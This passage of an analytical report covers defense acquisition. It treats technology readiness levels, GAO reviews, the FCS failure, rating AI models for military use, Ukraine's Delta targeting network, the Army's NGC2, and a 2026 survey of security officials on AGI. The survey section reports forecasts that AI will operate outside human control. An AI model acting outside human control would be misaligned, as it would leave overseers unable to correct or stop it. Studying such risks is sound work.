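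Levels 5 and 6 leave the most room for argument because both depend on what counts as a "relevant environment". The Pentagon defines the term as conditions that include the most important and most stressful parts of real use. A seeker that finds a tank on a cool, clear morning has not met this standard if troops will also need it at noon in a desert, when the sand may be as warm as the tank. Developers don't have to test every condition, but they need enough data or accepted theory to cover the ones they skip.

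The program manager begins an assessment by proposing a list of critical technologies, those the system depends on that are new or used in a new way. A team of outside experts rates each one. The service's acquisition executive reviews the report, the under secretary for research and engineering gives an independent opinion, and the official in charge of Milestone B makes the final judgment.

The experts are not fully independent, because the program manager helps choose them, supplies much of their evidence and prepares the report of their findings. A technology also gets no rating unless someone lists it as critical. GAO found that 11 programs had entered the Pentagon's five-year rapid route since 2018 without identifying any critical technologies. The Army identified the XM30's critical technologies only after the program had been on that route for about seven years, and it then judged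 several of them immature.

### What GAO wants officials to know, and when

GAO made the levels part of a broader method it calls knowledge-based acquisition, in which a program gets more money only after its managers have learned what they need to know for the next step.

When a program starts, its technologies should have reached level 7, and its requirements should be achievable with the available money and time. By the critical design review, about midway through development, engineers should have finished at least 90 percent of the drawings and tested a prototype of the whole design. Before production, the factory should be able to make the critical parts consistently within tolerance, and a prototype built like the final product should have worked in realistic conditions.

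GAO chose these points because late changes are expensive. Suppose the seeker turns out to need a larger lens. At program start, an engineer can change a drawing. After the design review, the team may have to redesign the missile's nose, and during production the company may also have to scrap its tools.

GAO's standard of level 7 is stricter than the Pentagon's, which accepts level 6 for the start of development. GAO pointed out in 2010 that the Army had used the lower standard to forecast when the FCS technologies would mature. Level 7 is better evidence of maturity, but reaching it can be very expensive for something like a new kind of ship hull. GAO itself accepts level 6 for satellites, because developers can't easily test a prototype in space.

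The Navy's Constellation frigate shows why starting with mature technology is not enough. The Navy based it on a European warship already in service, so it had much less to invent than the Army had with FCS. But according to GAO, the Navy committed more than $3.4 billion to six ships before it had finished the basic and functional design. In November 2025 it cut the planned fleet from 20 ships to two. The Navy could have caught this mistake by using GAO's design checkpoint, but not by using TRLs.

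### Whether mature technology saves money

GAO's 1999 report compared the maturity of programs' technologies at the start with their later cost growth. The Comanche helicopter and the tank-hunting submunition for ATACMS, both of which the Army later cancelled, had started with some technologies at level 3 or below. Their development costs had grown by 101 percent and 88 percent. A satellite solar array at level 6 and new electronic controls for a Jaguar car at level 8 had no cost growth.

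In a larger comparison in 2006, GAO reported that programs with mature technologies at the start of development had exceeded their first full estimates of development cost by an average of 4.8 percent, compared with 34.9 percent for programs with immature technologies. On a $10 billion estimate, those overruns would be about $0.5 billion and $3.5 billion.

These figures don't measure how much a program would save by waiting for its technology to mature. Easy projects, such as cruise control for a Jaguar, mature sooner than hard ones, such as a stealthy helicopter, and would probably have smaller overruns anyway. Suppose easy programs always overrun by 5 percent and hard ones by 35 percent, however mature their technology is. If all the easy programs start with mature technology and all the hard ones with immature technology, the comparison will show almost exactly GAO's gap, even though waiting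 would save nothing.

The accounting also favors mature programs. Before development formally begins, the Army can spend $1 billion making a seeker work without the money counting as an overrun, but the same spending afterward may well count as one.

Still, part of the effect is probably real. If the seeker needs an extra year of work, a laboratory team of 50 can do it before the program starts. Once the program is under way, another 1,000 people may be designing the rest of the missile around a part whose size and power needs could still change. FCS had this problem with its radios and armor.

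GAO cites a newer example, the F-15EX fighter, which entered the rapid route with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. But the F-15EX is an updated version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972, so its success is weak evidence of how waiting would have affected a more ambitious program.

### From policy to law

When FCS passed Milestone B in 2003, the maturity standard was a Pentagon policy that officials could set aside. Congress made it law in January 2006, requiring the official who approved Milestone B for a major program to certify that its technology had worked in a relevant environment (technology readiness level 6). The law allowed waivers, but the Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Deskbook* (2009) said the department would grant them only in extraordinary circumstances and that the responsible officials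 could not delegate the certification.

President Obama signed the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act in May 2009, about six weeks after Gates announced his decision on FCS. The act created a stronger independent cost office and required the Pentagon's research director to assess the maturity of critical technologies and the risk of integrating them. It called for competing prototypes and a preliminary design review before Milestone B, though officials could waive these too. It also made cancellation the default for programs with the worst growth in unit cost. FCS had passed Milestone B in 2003 but did not reach its preliminary design review until 2009. Under the new rules, it would have needed a waiver or another six years of work before Milestone B.

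In its defense act for fiscal 2016, Congress created a way around the certification, a rapid route formally called the middle tier of acquisition. Programs on this route do not legally count as major defense acquisition programs, whatever they cost, so the certification does not apply to them while they remain on it. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs it reviewed between 2018 and 2025 had entered the route with immature technologies, some at only level 3 or 4. The Pentagon plans to spend at least $49 billion on 23 of the largest programs currently on the route.

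Prototyping is a sensible way to mature a technology, so a low maturity rating at entry is not always a mistake. It becomes a problem when planners also expect usable equipment within five years. The program to put new commercial engines on the B-52 bomber began on the rapid route and is now expected to take 14 years to provide a first capability. In July 2026 GAO recommended that programs on this route either start with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

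### What the reforms of 2025 and 2026 changed

The latest reforms kept readiness assessments. The Pentagon's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, published in November 2025, tells acquisition executives to apply them rigorously throughout development. It also orders a review of how many milestone meetings programs need, reduces oversight of testing, and calls for demonstrations of existing or new technology to replace the long studies that compare alternatives before a program starts.

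That last change has some merit. The Army assumed the conclusion of its analysis for FCS, whereas Have Blue's test flights settled the main question about stealth. But demonstrating one product does not show officials whether a cheaper one would be good enough. The Congressional Budget Office's comparison did show them this for the Ground Combat Vehicle.

The cuts to testing are more worrying. In May 2025 Hegseth reduced the Pentagon's independent operational test office (DOT&E) to 46 people, about half its previous size. In the office's *2025 Annual Report*, its director describes resetting its priorities to support the new strategy. The office exists partly to tell leaders when equipment is not ready, and a smaller staff will find this harder to do while helping the same leaders field equipment faster.

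Congress pushed in the same direction. Its defense act for fiscal 2026 has 81 provisions on acquisition policy and reform, according to *FY 2026 NDAA*, a review by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The House Armed Services Committee's *Reforming Acquisition to Deliver for Our Warfighters* describes the act's main objective as equipping troops quickly and as cost-effectively as practicable. A program can be both fast and technically mature if it leaves out the parts that aren't ready, but if it keeps them in, a faster decision only makes the problems appear sooner.

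### Why mature parts can make an immature system

TRLs rate technologies one at a time. By RAND's count, most FCS technologies had reached level 6 by 2009, but the network meant to connect them still did not work.

Researchers led by Brian Sauser at the Stevens Institute of Technology proposed integration readiness levels to fill this gap. Their scale runs from 1, when engineers have identified a connection between two parts, to 9, when the connection has worked in missions. They combined this scale with technology readiness levels (TRLs) to produce a system score. For two equally mature parts, the score is t(1 + r)/2, where t is their TRL and r is their integration level, each divided by nine. Two parts at TRL 7 with a connection at level 2 score 0.48. Raising the connection to level 9 would increase the score to 0.78.

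The formula draws attention to weak connections, but the result is less precise than it looks. The levels are ranks, so level 6 is not necessarily twice as mature as level 3. The formula can also overstate a system's maturity. If r is zero, the two mature parts still score 0.39, although a radio and a vehicle that cannot connect are useless as a system.

The 2025 strategy calls for both a TRL and an integration level for each critical technology. This is an improvement, but a technology may connect well to one part and badly to another, and a single integration level doesn't show the difference. The final FCS plan had 14 systems, which makes up to 91 pairwise connections. Even good scores for every pair would not have revealed the hardest FCS problem, which appeared only when dozens of radios had to work as one network.

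Technology that works on its own can also fail when people use it. In August 2025 the Pentagon adopted a separate scale for how ready a technology is for human use (Department of Defense, *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels*, 2025). The IVAS headset shows the need for such a scale, because its displays and sensors could all work while the soldier wearing it felt sick.

Any threshold that controls money gives people a reason to score generously. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that contractors' managers can be too optimistic about maturity, especially before the government awards a contract. They may not have to lie, since they can often choose an easier test environment or define the technology narrowly, as happened with the FCS battery.

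### GAO's turn to iterative development

Strict maturity tests can also keep out good technology that changes quickly. If a program fixes its requirements, spends years proving each component and delivers after a decade, its computers will already be obsolete. In 2026, GAO compared this to a company that spends ten years and $10 billion on a smartphone without letting a customer try it.

GAO has revised its advice accordingly. In a presentation, it contrasted its traditional criteria, designed mainly for hardware and linear development, with newer ones for products that mix hardware and software. The newer method starts with a "minimum viable product", the smallest set of capabilities that users would find worth having. Developers test it with users, deliver it, and add capabilities in later versions. Managers review the case for the product at least every six months and drop what isn't working.

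This changes the timing, but a program needs mature technologies either way. GAO still wants every technology in the first version to reach level 7 by the time product development begins. The program leaves less mature technologies for a later version, so it can use new technology without depending on it.

Only 16 of the 48 programs that GAO assessed in 2026 had built, started or planned a minimum viable product that met all of GAO's criteria. Forty-five collected users' opinions or planned to, but only 13 had or planned formal agreements to keep users involved.

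The evidence for the method is limited because GAO studied 14 companies that it had chosen partly for their innovation and financial success. Failed companies may have used the same methods, and GAO would not have seen them. The method also fits a submarine's software much better than its hull. A phone maker can sell a modest first version and replace it a year later, but the Navy will keep a submarine for decades.

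### Rating an AI model

The Pentagon has a separate TRL table for software. At level 6, a program must handle realistic problems at full scale in a laboratory while partly connected to existing systems. At level 7, it must also cope with real users, heavy loads, security threats and limited bandwidth. These levels work well for software that counts trucks in drone video, because its function is clear and testers can list the conditions that matter, such as altitude, weather and camouflage.

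A general-purpose AI model has no single function or environment. The same model might deserve a maturity rating of 9 for summarizing routine reports, 5 for translating noisy radio calls in a rare dialect, and 2 for planning a brigade's attack. Averaging these ratings would be meaningless. Officials can sensibly rate only a particular version of the model doing a particular job in particular conditions.

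*Futures of artificial intelligence through technology readiness levels* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) applies this idea by plotting each kind of AI by readiness and generality. For example, a robot that vacuums floors is at readiness level 9, but one that could clean a whole house would rate much lower. The individual ratings are now old, but the charts can still help buyers notice when a salesman proves that a narrow product works and then describes a broad one.

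*Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin et al., 2022) proposed a more detailed scheme with ten levels, from 0 to 9, and a review at each. Developers keep a "card" that records the model's data, assumptions and known weaknesses, and they return to an earlier level when new data or a failed test requires it. The scheme suits a team building its own model for one purpose. It is harder to apply when a military buys access to a commercial model, because the buyer usually can't inspect the training data and the supplier may replace the model every few months.

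Guidance from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office divides testing into four parts, covering the model alone, the model inside a larger system, the people using it, and the whole system under realistic conditions. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons also requires new tests when machine learning changes how a system operates.

Retesting each new model is the right rule, but it takes many trials. If a system has a failure rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives a p of about 3/n, so testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. If a new model arrives every four months, they have to run 25 trials a day to finish before the next one. A January 2026 Pentagon strategy calls for deploying new commercial models within 30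 days of public release, which would require 100 trials a day.

Computers can easily run that many translation tests, but no army can hold 100 field exercises a day. The calculation also assumes the trials resemble real use, and an enemy will look for situations the testers left out.

TRLs are therefore most useful for capability claims about a stated task, such as whether a model can translate a given dialect over a bad radio link. They help somewhat with fielding claims, since a rating of 4 is a good reason to doubt a promise of delivery next year, but even a rating of 9 doesn't settle the price, security approvals or user training. TRLs are almost no help in judging a claim that AI will decide a war, because they don't measure how an enemy will respond.

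The scale is least suited to forecasts of AGI. In the fiscal 2026 defense act, Congress created an AI Futures Steering Committee to consider AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI (Thompson Hine 2026). The committee has no finished AGI system to test and no agreed function to test it for. It could rate AGI at level 1 or 2, but the rating would give it very little information about when AGI will arrive, because the scale measures what developers have already shown, not how fast they are progressing. The FCS technologies matured years late, but the first F-117 flew in 1981, six years after a stealth aircraft would probably have rated only a 2 or 3.

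## 2022–2026: Ukraine's commercial battlefield networks

In 2014, five years after the Pentagon cancelled FCS, Ukrainian troops fighting Russian-backed separatists had Soviet maps from the 1980s that showed empty fields where villages now stood. According to Global Village Space, soldiers asked a volunteer group, Army SOS, for new ones. Instead of printing thousands of pages, the volunteers had programmers in Kyiv put satellite maps on tablets and smartphones. Ukraine built on efforts like this, using mostly commercially available products, to create a battlefield network that does much of what the U.S. Army had wanted from FCS.

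### The parts and how they join

The tablet program became Kropyva ("nettle"). According to Cooper's *….and now something entirely different…*, a soldier marks an enemy position on the screen, and the program sends it to nearby guns and coordinates their fire so that several guns in different places can hit the target together. Gunners previously worked out their aim from printed tables, which could take 15 minutes.

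GIS Arta, another artillery program, helps choose which gun should fire at a target. New America's *How Ukraine's "Uber for Artillery" is Leading the Software War Against Russia* compares it to a ride-hailing app. The program's algorithm weighs the type of target, the distance and the guns' positions, then assigns the job to an available unit.

Delta, the wider map, came from Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that was flying reconnaissance drones for the artillery in 2014. Its sightings had to pass through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often left before the guns could fire. According to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, the group's engineers began Delta in 2016 as a shared digital map. It now also takes in drone video, satellite images and reports from scouts, and it runs in a web browser or on a phone. Anyone who opens a marker can see who reported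 the object and contact them. The servers are abroad, where Russian missiles can't reach them.

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, connects all this at the front. It also let Ukraine avoid the hardest problem in FCS, relaying messages among radios that were all moving. A Starlink terminal sends data to a satellite, so it doesn't need nearby radios to relay it, and a hill between two units doesn't block the connection. SpaceX had already built the network for civilian customers.

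### One target, from sighting to impact

Suppose a small drone spots a Russian howitzer in a tree line. The video reaches an underground command post, where software may already have drawn a colored frame around the gun. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a New York Times report from such posts, describes how a duty officer then logs the coordinates and a diamond appears on the map of every unit nearby. The officer can check when anyone first saw the howitzer, which Ukrainian units have attacked it and how many times, so that nobody wastes shells on a gun that has already been destroyed.

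If the commander chooses artillery, the target goes to a gun crew, who aim and fire. According to RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*, a 155mm shell takes 75 seconds to travel 25 kilometers. The drone crew watches where it lands and can send a correction.

A battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps told the Times that the time between the report of a position and the first shots has fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. The first shell's flight time brings the total to roughly four to six minutes. In that time a soldier can walk 350 to 500 meters, and a truck moving at 30 kilometers an hour can travel two or three kilometers. Artillery is still much better against stationary targets, and units often send attack drones after moving ones.

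Other reports describe larger improvements. The analyst Adrien Fontanellaz, quoted in *There's a Good Reason the Russian Air Force Is Faltering*, credits Kropyva with cutting the time to engage an unplanned target from three minutes to one, and the time to answer enemy artillery from five minutes to 30 seconds. Briefly's *Ukraine's digital war tool cut the time between finding and striking* reports that the time to pass on a sighting, not including the strike itself, fell from as much as 72 hours to two minutes. A NATO official said Ukrainian crews could ready a German-made howitzer in 50 seconds, while German and Dutch crews needed 20 minutes, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO calls new software developed by Ukrainian Army an "Artillery Uber"*. A gap that large probably reflects different procedures as well as better software.

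These figures measure different intervals, and most come from people who use or admire the tools and gave no supporting data. The chief of staff's estimate is the most useful because it covers nearly the whole sequence, but it describes only one unit. All the accounts agree that the process got faster, and a drop from 20 minutes to five is too large to be explained by enthusiasm alone.

### How it compares with FCS

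| Function | FCS | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Shared picture | Planners wanted a nearly perfect map; the network was still failing with 30 radios | Delta, on phones and laptops; soldiers added over 600,000 enemy objects a month in 2024 |
| Sensor-to-shooter link | Networked cannon and missile launcher, both cancelled | Three to five minutes from report to first shot, in one unit's account |
| Unmanned scouts | Four sizes of drone planned; the one that went ahead as a spin-out was later cancelled | Drone crews planned about 106,000 missions a month through Delta in 2024 |
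| Vehicle survivability | Information was to replace armor; the weight limit rose from 19 tons to 30 | Not achieved |
| Cost | $14 billion to $19 billion, with no brigade | No full figure; volunteers' work, NATO money, donated phones and a commercial service |
| Years to field | Never; the target date slipped to 12 years after Milestone B | A few months for the first Kropyva; eight years from Delta's start to official adoption |

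The last row is less flattering to Ukraine than most accounts suggest. Aerorozvidka's co-founder Yaroslav Honchar told the Times that the Ukrainian army largely resisted Delta for years and kept its paper maps. Delta spread only after the full invasion of February 2022, when Honchar used it in nearly encircled Kyiv to combine intelligence with tips from civilians who saw tanks drive past their houses. The government formally adopted it in August 2024. People were using Delta well before that approval, which took longer than the failure of FCS.

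The number of objects on the map also doesn't show how many Russians are missing from it. Several soldiers may report the same tank, and a well-hidden tank gets no marker. Drones watch the front around the clock, so Delta probably misses a much smaller share of the enemy than US sensors did in Operation Anaconda, but that share can't be calculated from Delta's totals.

### Why it worked

FCS had to develop its radios, vehicles and much of its software at the same time. The Ukrainians started with phones, tablets, cheap drones and a satellite service that already worked, and wrote only the software they lacked. Almost none of their technology would have rated below technology readiness level 7 when they began using it.

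They also started small. The CSIS study compares Delta to Amazon, which sold only books before it expanded to other goods. Developers added each new function after users ran into a problem. For example, once drones filled the front, units were jamming their own side's aircraft and competing for frequencies, so the developers wrote a scheduling tool called Mission Control, which looks much like a spreadsheet. A territorial defense battalion wrote Vezha, a program for analyzing drone video, and the defense ministry later connected it to Delta. Delta's team put out more than 30 releases in 2022, whereas a single design change in FCS could take more than a year.

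Individual failures did little damage. Delta's messaging tool was clumsy and slow to spread, but soldiers who disliked it could keep using the map. Equipment was also expendable. A US officer told DefenseScoop that the Ukrainians were losing more than 3,000 handheld radios and 300 Starlink terminals a month. Soldiers got good at repairs, and local suppliers made covers to hide the terminals' heat.

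The CSIS study, which relies partly on conversations with the developers, found that Delta had been improving faster since the defense ministry took it over in 2023 than it had under the volunteers alone, despite trouble with hiring and regulations. This doesn't support the conclusion that volunteers succeed where ministries fail. The war probably did more than either the volunteers or the ministry. It gave everyone a reason to accept unfinished software on soldiers' own phones, where the program that protects military data was voluntary, and a peacetime army would have a hard time justifying that.

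### What the networks did not deliver

In Ukraine, a crew's knowledge of where the enemy is does not keep a light vehicle safe. Both sides use drones to find vehicles, and in the miles-wide "kill zone" along the front, either side can spot and hit almost anything that moves.

The network is much better at killing than at protecting because it allows second attempts. In the attack that Méheut and Konovalova watched, the first drone missed a running soldier, and the duty officer passed the location to two other units. If each drone has a 40 percent chance of hitting, there is a 78 percent chance that at least one of three will hit. An officer in a bunker can keep trying, but the crew of a thinly armored FCS vehicle would have needed the network to work every time before the enemy's first shot.

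Ukraine did not get an easy breakthrough either. According to the Times report, Delta helped bring Russian advances to a near standstill, an important achievement for a smaller army. But mines, trenches and artillery also stop attacks, so Delta's contribution is hard to isolate. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* reports that confirmed drone hits in the system almost doubled, from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June. The count includes hits on Russian drones as well as on soldiers and vehicles, so part of the rise may only mean that there were more drones to shoot down.

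Russia has similar tools. RUSI describes Strelets, a system that connects Russian scouts and drones to artillery, and reports that Russian units can complete a targeting cycle in three minutes when everything works, though others take 30. Russia's best times are about as good as the Khartiia battalion's. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told the Times that Russia was developing an equivalent to Delta but that Ukraine still had an edge. That edge is useful, but it is not the decisive "lockout" that the theorists of 1999 expected.

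### Dependence on one company

Ukraine depends on Starlink much as FCS depended on outside radio programs, except that the supplier is a foreign company.

Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Elon Musk ordered SpaceX to shut off Starlink coverage over part of Kherson province during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the fall of 2022 (summarized in The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*). The reported order was separate from the better-known dispute over coverage near Crimea (Daily Asian Age, 2025).

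Starlink's later failures were accidents. On the night of July 24, 2025, a software fault took the service down worldwide. Forces News reports that Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, announced the loss along the entire front at 22:41 and the recovery at 01:05. Crews kept flying strike missions, but without video. Another worldwide outage hit the front on September 15, and service began to return after about half an hour, according to Euromaidan Press' *Frontline without internet*.

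The most serious case so far came in October 2026, during a quarrel between Presidents Trump and Zelensky. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) explains that Ukraine had been using SpaceX's satellites since the spring to guide drones against moving targets dozens or hundreds of kilometers behind the front. On October 14 those drones began losing their connection at speeds above 160 kilometers an hour, and several operations failed. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 the next day, low enough to affect a truck on a good road, and then rose again. However, Meduza's *Starlink service for Ukraine's military fully resumes* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian defense ministry source said on October 15 that the service was working normally on the move.

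Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) says SpaceX acted at the White House's request and without warning. The US government did not officially confirm imposing any limits. Whoever gave the order, someone outside Ukraine was able to disable one of its best weapons overnight by changing a setting. Buying a finished commercial service saved Ukraine years of development but exposed it to this risk.

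### Ukrainian teams against NATO units

Ukraine's earlier exercises with NATO mostly tested whether its software could exchange data with allied systems. In September 2024, for instance, its navy used Delta to coordinate more than 50 unmanned craft at an exercise in Portugal. But in Estonia in 2025, Ukrainian drone units played against allied formations and, according to the Times, decimated them in simulated attacks. A Ukrainian officer with the call sign Crow said "it was like a carnival for us," recalling that vehicles appeared nonstop on Delta's screen and could each be destroyed with a click.

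This is a warning to NATO armies, but it is weaker evidence for the software than it first appears. The drones fired nothing, and the main account of the lopsided result comes from the winning side. Unlike Russian troops, the allied troops had not spent three years learning to hide from drones. Based on Biddle's argument about force employment, we would expect skilled users of a new weapon to rout such a unit, whereas the same Ukrainians with the same software have not been able to rout the Russian army.

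### The US Army tries the same approach

In May 2026 Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll told the Senate that Delta joins every Ukrainian drone, sensor and weapon in a single network, and added, "Ours does not." The Army's answer is Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which should let soldiers and commanders use one set of data instead of separate systems for artillery, supply and airspace. It has four layers: radios and satellite links, computers, shared data, and applications.

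In July 2025, the Army gave its first prototype agreement to a team led by Anduril, a defense technology company, for the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado. It gave a second to Lockheed Martin for the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. Both divisions then began a series of exercises, changing the software as they went.

On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, a technology official in the Army's information office, wrote that the Army should treat the 4th Division's prototype as "very high risk" because an enemy might gain lasting, undetectable access to it. Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'* lists the main findings: any authorized user could see all the data, the system kept no record of what users did, and several outside companies' applications had serious flaws.

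Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and its partner Palantir said the reviewers had found no vulnerabilities in Palantir's own platform, according to a Reuters report in The Sunday Guardian. The Army said it had reduced the risks, Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. The Army's chief information officer, Leo Garciga, said most of the problems had taken days or weeks to fix, though one application still needed work.

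The memo is evidence both for and against this way of buying. The Army had given soldiers a prototype that kept no record of its users' actions, which made it a poor place for military secrets. But reviewers found the flaws in a trial, within about two months of the award, when they were easy to fix. By the summer of 2026 the Army was scanning each application before and after adding it. In one test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving oddly and isolated it automatically, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

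#### What the tests found

In May 2026 the 4th Division trained under jamming and hacking modeled on real threats, which the brigade in Task Force XXI had not faced. The U.S. Army's *Emulating the invisible threat* says soldiers were frustrated at first and then found ways around the disruption. DefenseScoop reported that observers still thought an enemy would very probably detect any command post with a noticeable signature.

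The largest test came in July, when about 10,000 people spent ten days at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert, with a dedicated opposing force. Soldiers found the live map of friendly units and some of the AI applications useful, according to DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026). They also complained of dropped connections, missing data and overheated equipment. Some kept whiteboard maps as a backup, and soldiers draped wet T-shirts over Starlink terminals that overheated. Breaking Defense's *Wet tees on Starlink* (2026) quotes Shane Taylor, the general in charge of the program, asking whether such fixes might do before the Army spends "quadruple the cost" on special equipment, the kind of question FCS managers had rarely asked.

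Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, called the system "functional but not optimized" (Terrill, 2026, *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*). That seems fair, and it would also have fit Task Force XXI's network in 1997. The published accounts describe what worked and what broke, but they don't show whether NGC2 made the division harder to beat. The Army is expanding the system before answering that question, as it did in 1997.

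#### Contracts and cost

In June 2026 the Army picked Anduril to lead the shared data layer for both divisions and Lockheed to deploy it in the 25th. On September 30 it awarded Anduril $162.8 million for further work, under a contract that could reach $1.8 billion (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). Nine other companies will share $93.6 million over a year to write applications. The software is now on its way to I Corps, which commands troops in the Pacific.

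GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) praised the Army for listening to users and staying ready to replace products. The Army had asked for about $3.3 billion for NGC2 in fiscal 2026 and hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but GAO found that it had neither a schedule showing when each unit would be equipped nor an estimate of the total cost. Congress had already moved to withhold half of the 2026 money until it got more details, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*.

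Army officials told GAO that equipping the 4th Division cost more than $1 billion. At that price, equipping 15 divisions and corps would cost at least $15 billion, about as much as FCS cost, but unlike with FCS, units would get equipment they could use. The real figure could be quite different, because an armored division costs more to equip than an airborne one and prices may fall. Joseph Welch, who oversees the Army's command systems, expects NGC2 to cost at least 50 percent less than giving a division the older equipment.

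Still, the Army can achieve little of Ukraine's low cost by copying its software, because radios, satellite links and computers account for almost 90 percent of the 2026 budget request. Data and applications account for the rest. Ceder (2026) reported in October, in *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, that the schedule still depended on how much money the Army would have.

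### Was the vision right?

Believers in network-centric warfare can say they were right and early. Delta's developers deliberately followed Western ideas about networked command, and NATO helped pay for the first version hoping they would. The sequence in a Ukrainian command post resembles the one Alberts and colleagues described in 1999. CEPA compares Delta to the network of radar stations and observers that directed Britain's air defenses in 1940. ICDS, an Estonian research center, argues that connecting drones to the rest of the force has mattered more than their number.

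The more modest reading, reflected in the title of CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), is that armies have gained a much better way of finding and hitting targets, and the rest of war has adjusted to it. This reading fits the evidence better where FCS is concerned, because four years of war in Ukraine have not supported the idea that a network can replace armor.

Believers in the general theory of network-centric warfare have the better case that networks improve military capability, but a poor case that they determine who wins. A rough test came in February 2026, when Russian troops lost the Starlink service they had been using. OSW (2026), a Polish research center, reports that for several days they relied mainly on older means of communication, which by some accounts limited what they could do. By February 9, according to a Ukrainian specialist, Russia was delivering large numbers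 of terminals for its own satellites to the front and guiding more of its drones through a mesh network, in which radios relay one another's signals.

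## 2023–2026: What defense officials say and do about AGI

The Army's spending on NGC2 suggests that FCS has not deterred it from pursuing battlefield networks. Officials' views on AGI are less clear. The best evidence is a survey of 111 people who work on national security, conducted by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, between April 30 and July 15, 2026. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report that 87 percent of respondents had served in the US government.

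Most respondents expected AGI soon. The survey defined AGI-like systems as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Sixty-three percent expected such systems by 2032, and 80 percent by 2035. The median forecast for AI that significantly surpasses people in every domain was 2038, although twenty respondents said this would never happen.

These people were mostly wary of what AI would do if it worked. Sixty-two percent ranked AI speeding up decisions beyond human command among their top three military concerns, and 96 percent wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials who fear AGI may ask for caution just as those who doubt it is coming do, but only the doubters are applying the usual lesson of FCS.

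The median respondent saw a 33 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half of answers running from 15 to 75 percent. They may also have had different events in mind. While 87 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of lost control, only 26 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people by 2050. Many evidently thought that AI could operate outside human control without causing anything close to a disaster.

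The survey's organizers sometimes overstated their results. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro 2026) reports that the lead author said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33 percent, so the typical respondent thought it would probably not happen. According to the foreword, a majority put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. That majority was 61 percent of the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions, or about 34 of the 111 respondents.

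### Whom the survey reached

The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked respondents to suggest others, and offered each person $150. It did not try to draw a representative sample. About 93 percent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. People who dismiss AGI are less likely to choose that work, or to spend up to 50 minutes answering questions about AGI.

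The Future of Life Institute, which paid for the survey, organized a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A funder with that aim may influence which questions a survey asks retired generals, though it cannot change what they think.

Many respondents were also not defense officials. About 45 had worked in the Defense Department, or 47 percent of those with government experience, and the headline forecasts do not separate them from the diplomats, White House staff and academics. If all 111 respondents gave a date, roughly 22 did not expect AGI by 2035. Even if all 22 had worked in the Defense Department, just over half of the 45 would still have expected AGI by then.

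Officials who were not invited to take the survey may well be more doubtful. Several respondents complained about colleagues who "think they have time to act, react, and plan", and one wrote that the national security establishment "does not yet feel the AGI". This evidence is secondhand and comes from specialists, who in most fields think others neglect their subject. But it is a reason not to assume that an officer running a tank program shares the respondents' forecasts.

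### What the doubters say

Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in 2024 that AI was neither a panacea nor a Pandora's box. Martell had run machine learning at the ride-hailing company Lyft and knew that most useful AI is ordinary. He was speaking about AI in general rather than AGI, and warning against panic as much as hype.

Some of the survey's respondents went further and rejected the idea of AGI as a guide to policy. One argued that the military can improve its capabilities "independent of any judgment about likelihood of AGI/ASI". This is true of a tool that translates documents, which the Pentagon can replace next year, but much less true of a ship or a command system that will take 12 years to deliver.

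Others pointed to current performance. They thought that language models inherently make things up, and one wrote that companies' models "fail drastically in NatSec settings today". Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, and Philip Reiner, the institute's head, make a similar point in the survey's foreword. They write that algorithms fail "exactly where the data is dirtiest" and when the stakes are highest. These are good reasons to test a model before relying on it in a war, but weaker reasons to doubt a forecast for 2032, which is about models that nobody has built yet.

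The objection closest to the FCS experience came from a respondent who thought leaders "underestimate the difficulty of integrating LLMs and AI into military equipment." This objection is about fielding AI, so someone who holds it can also believe that a company will build AGI in 2032 and that the Army will still be trying to connect it to its radios in 2040. Respondents who named obstacles to military AI often agreed, citing incompatible data systems and slow purchasing. A few also distrusted AI companies, which they said define AGI in ways that attract investors.

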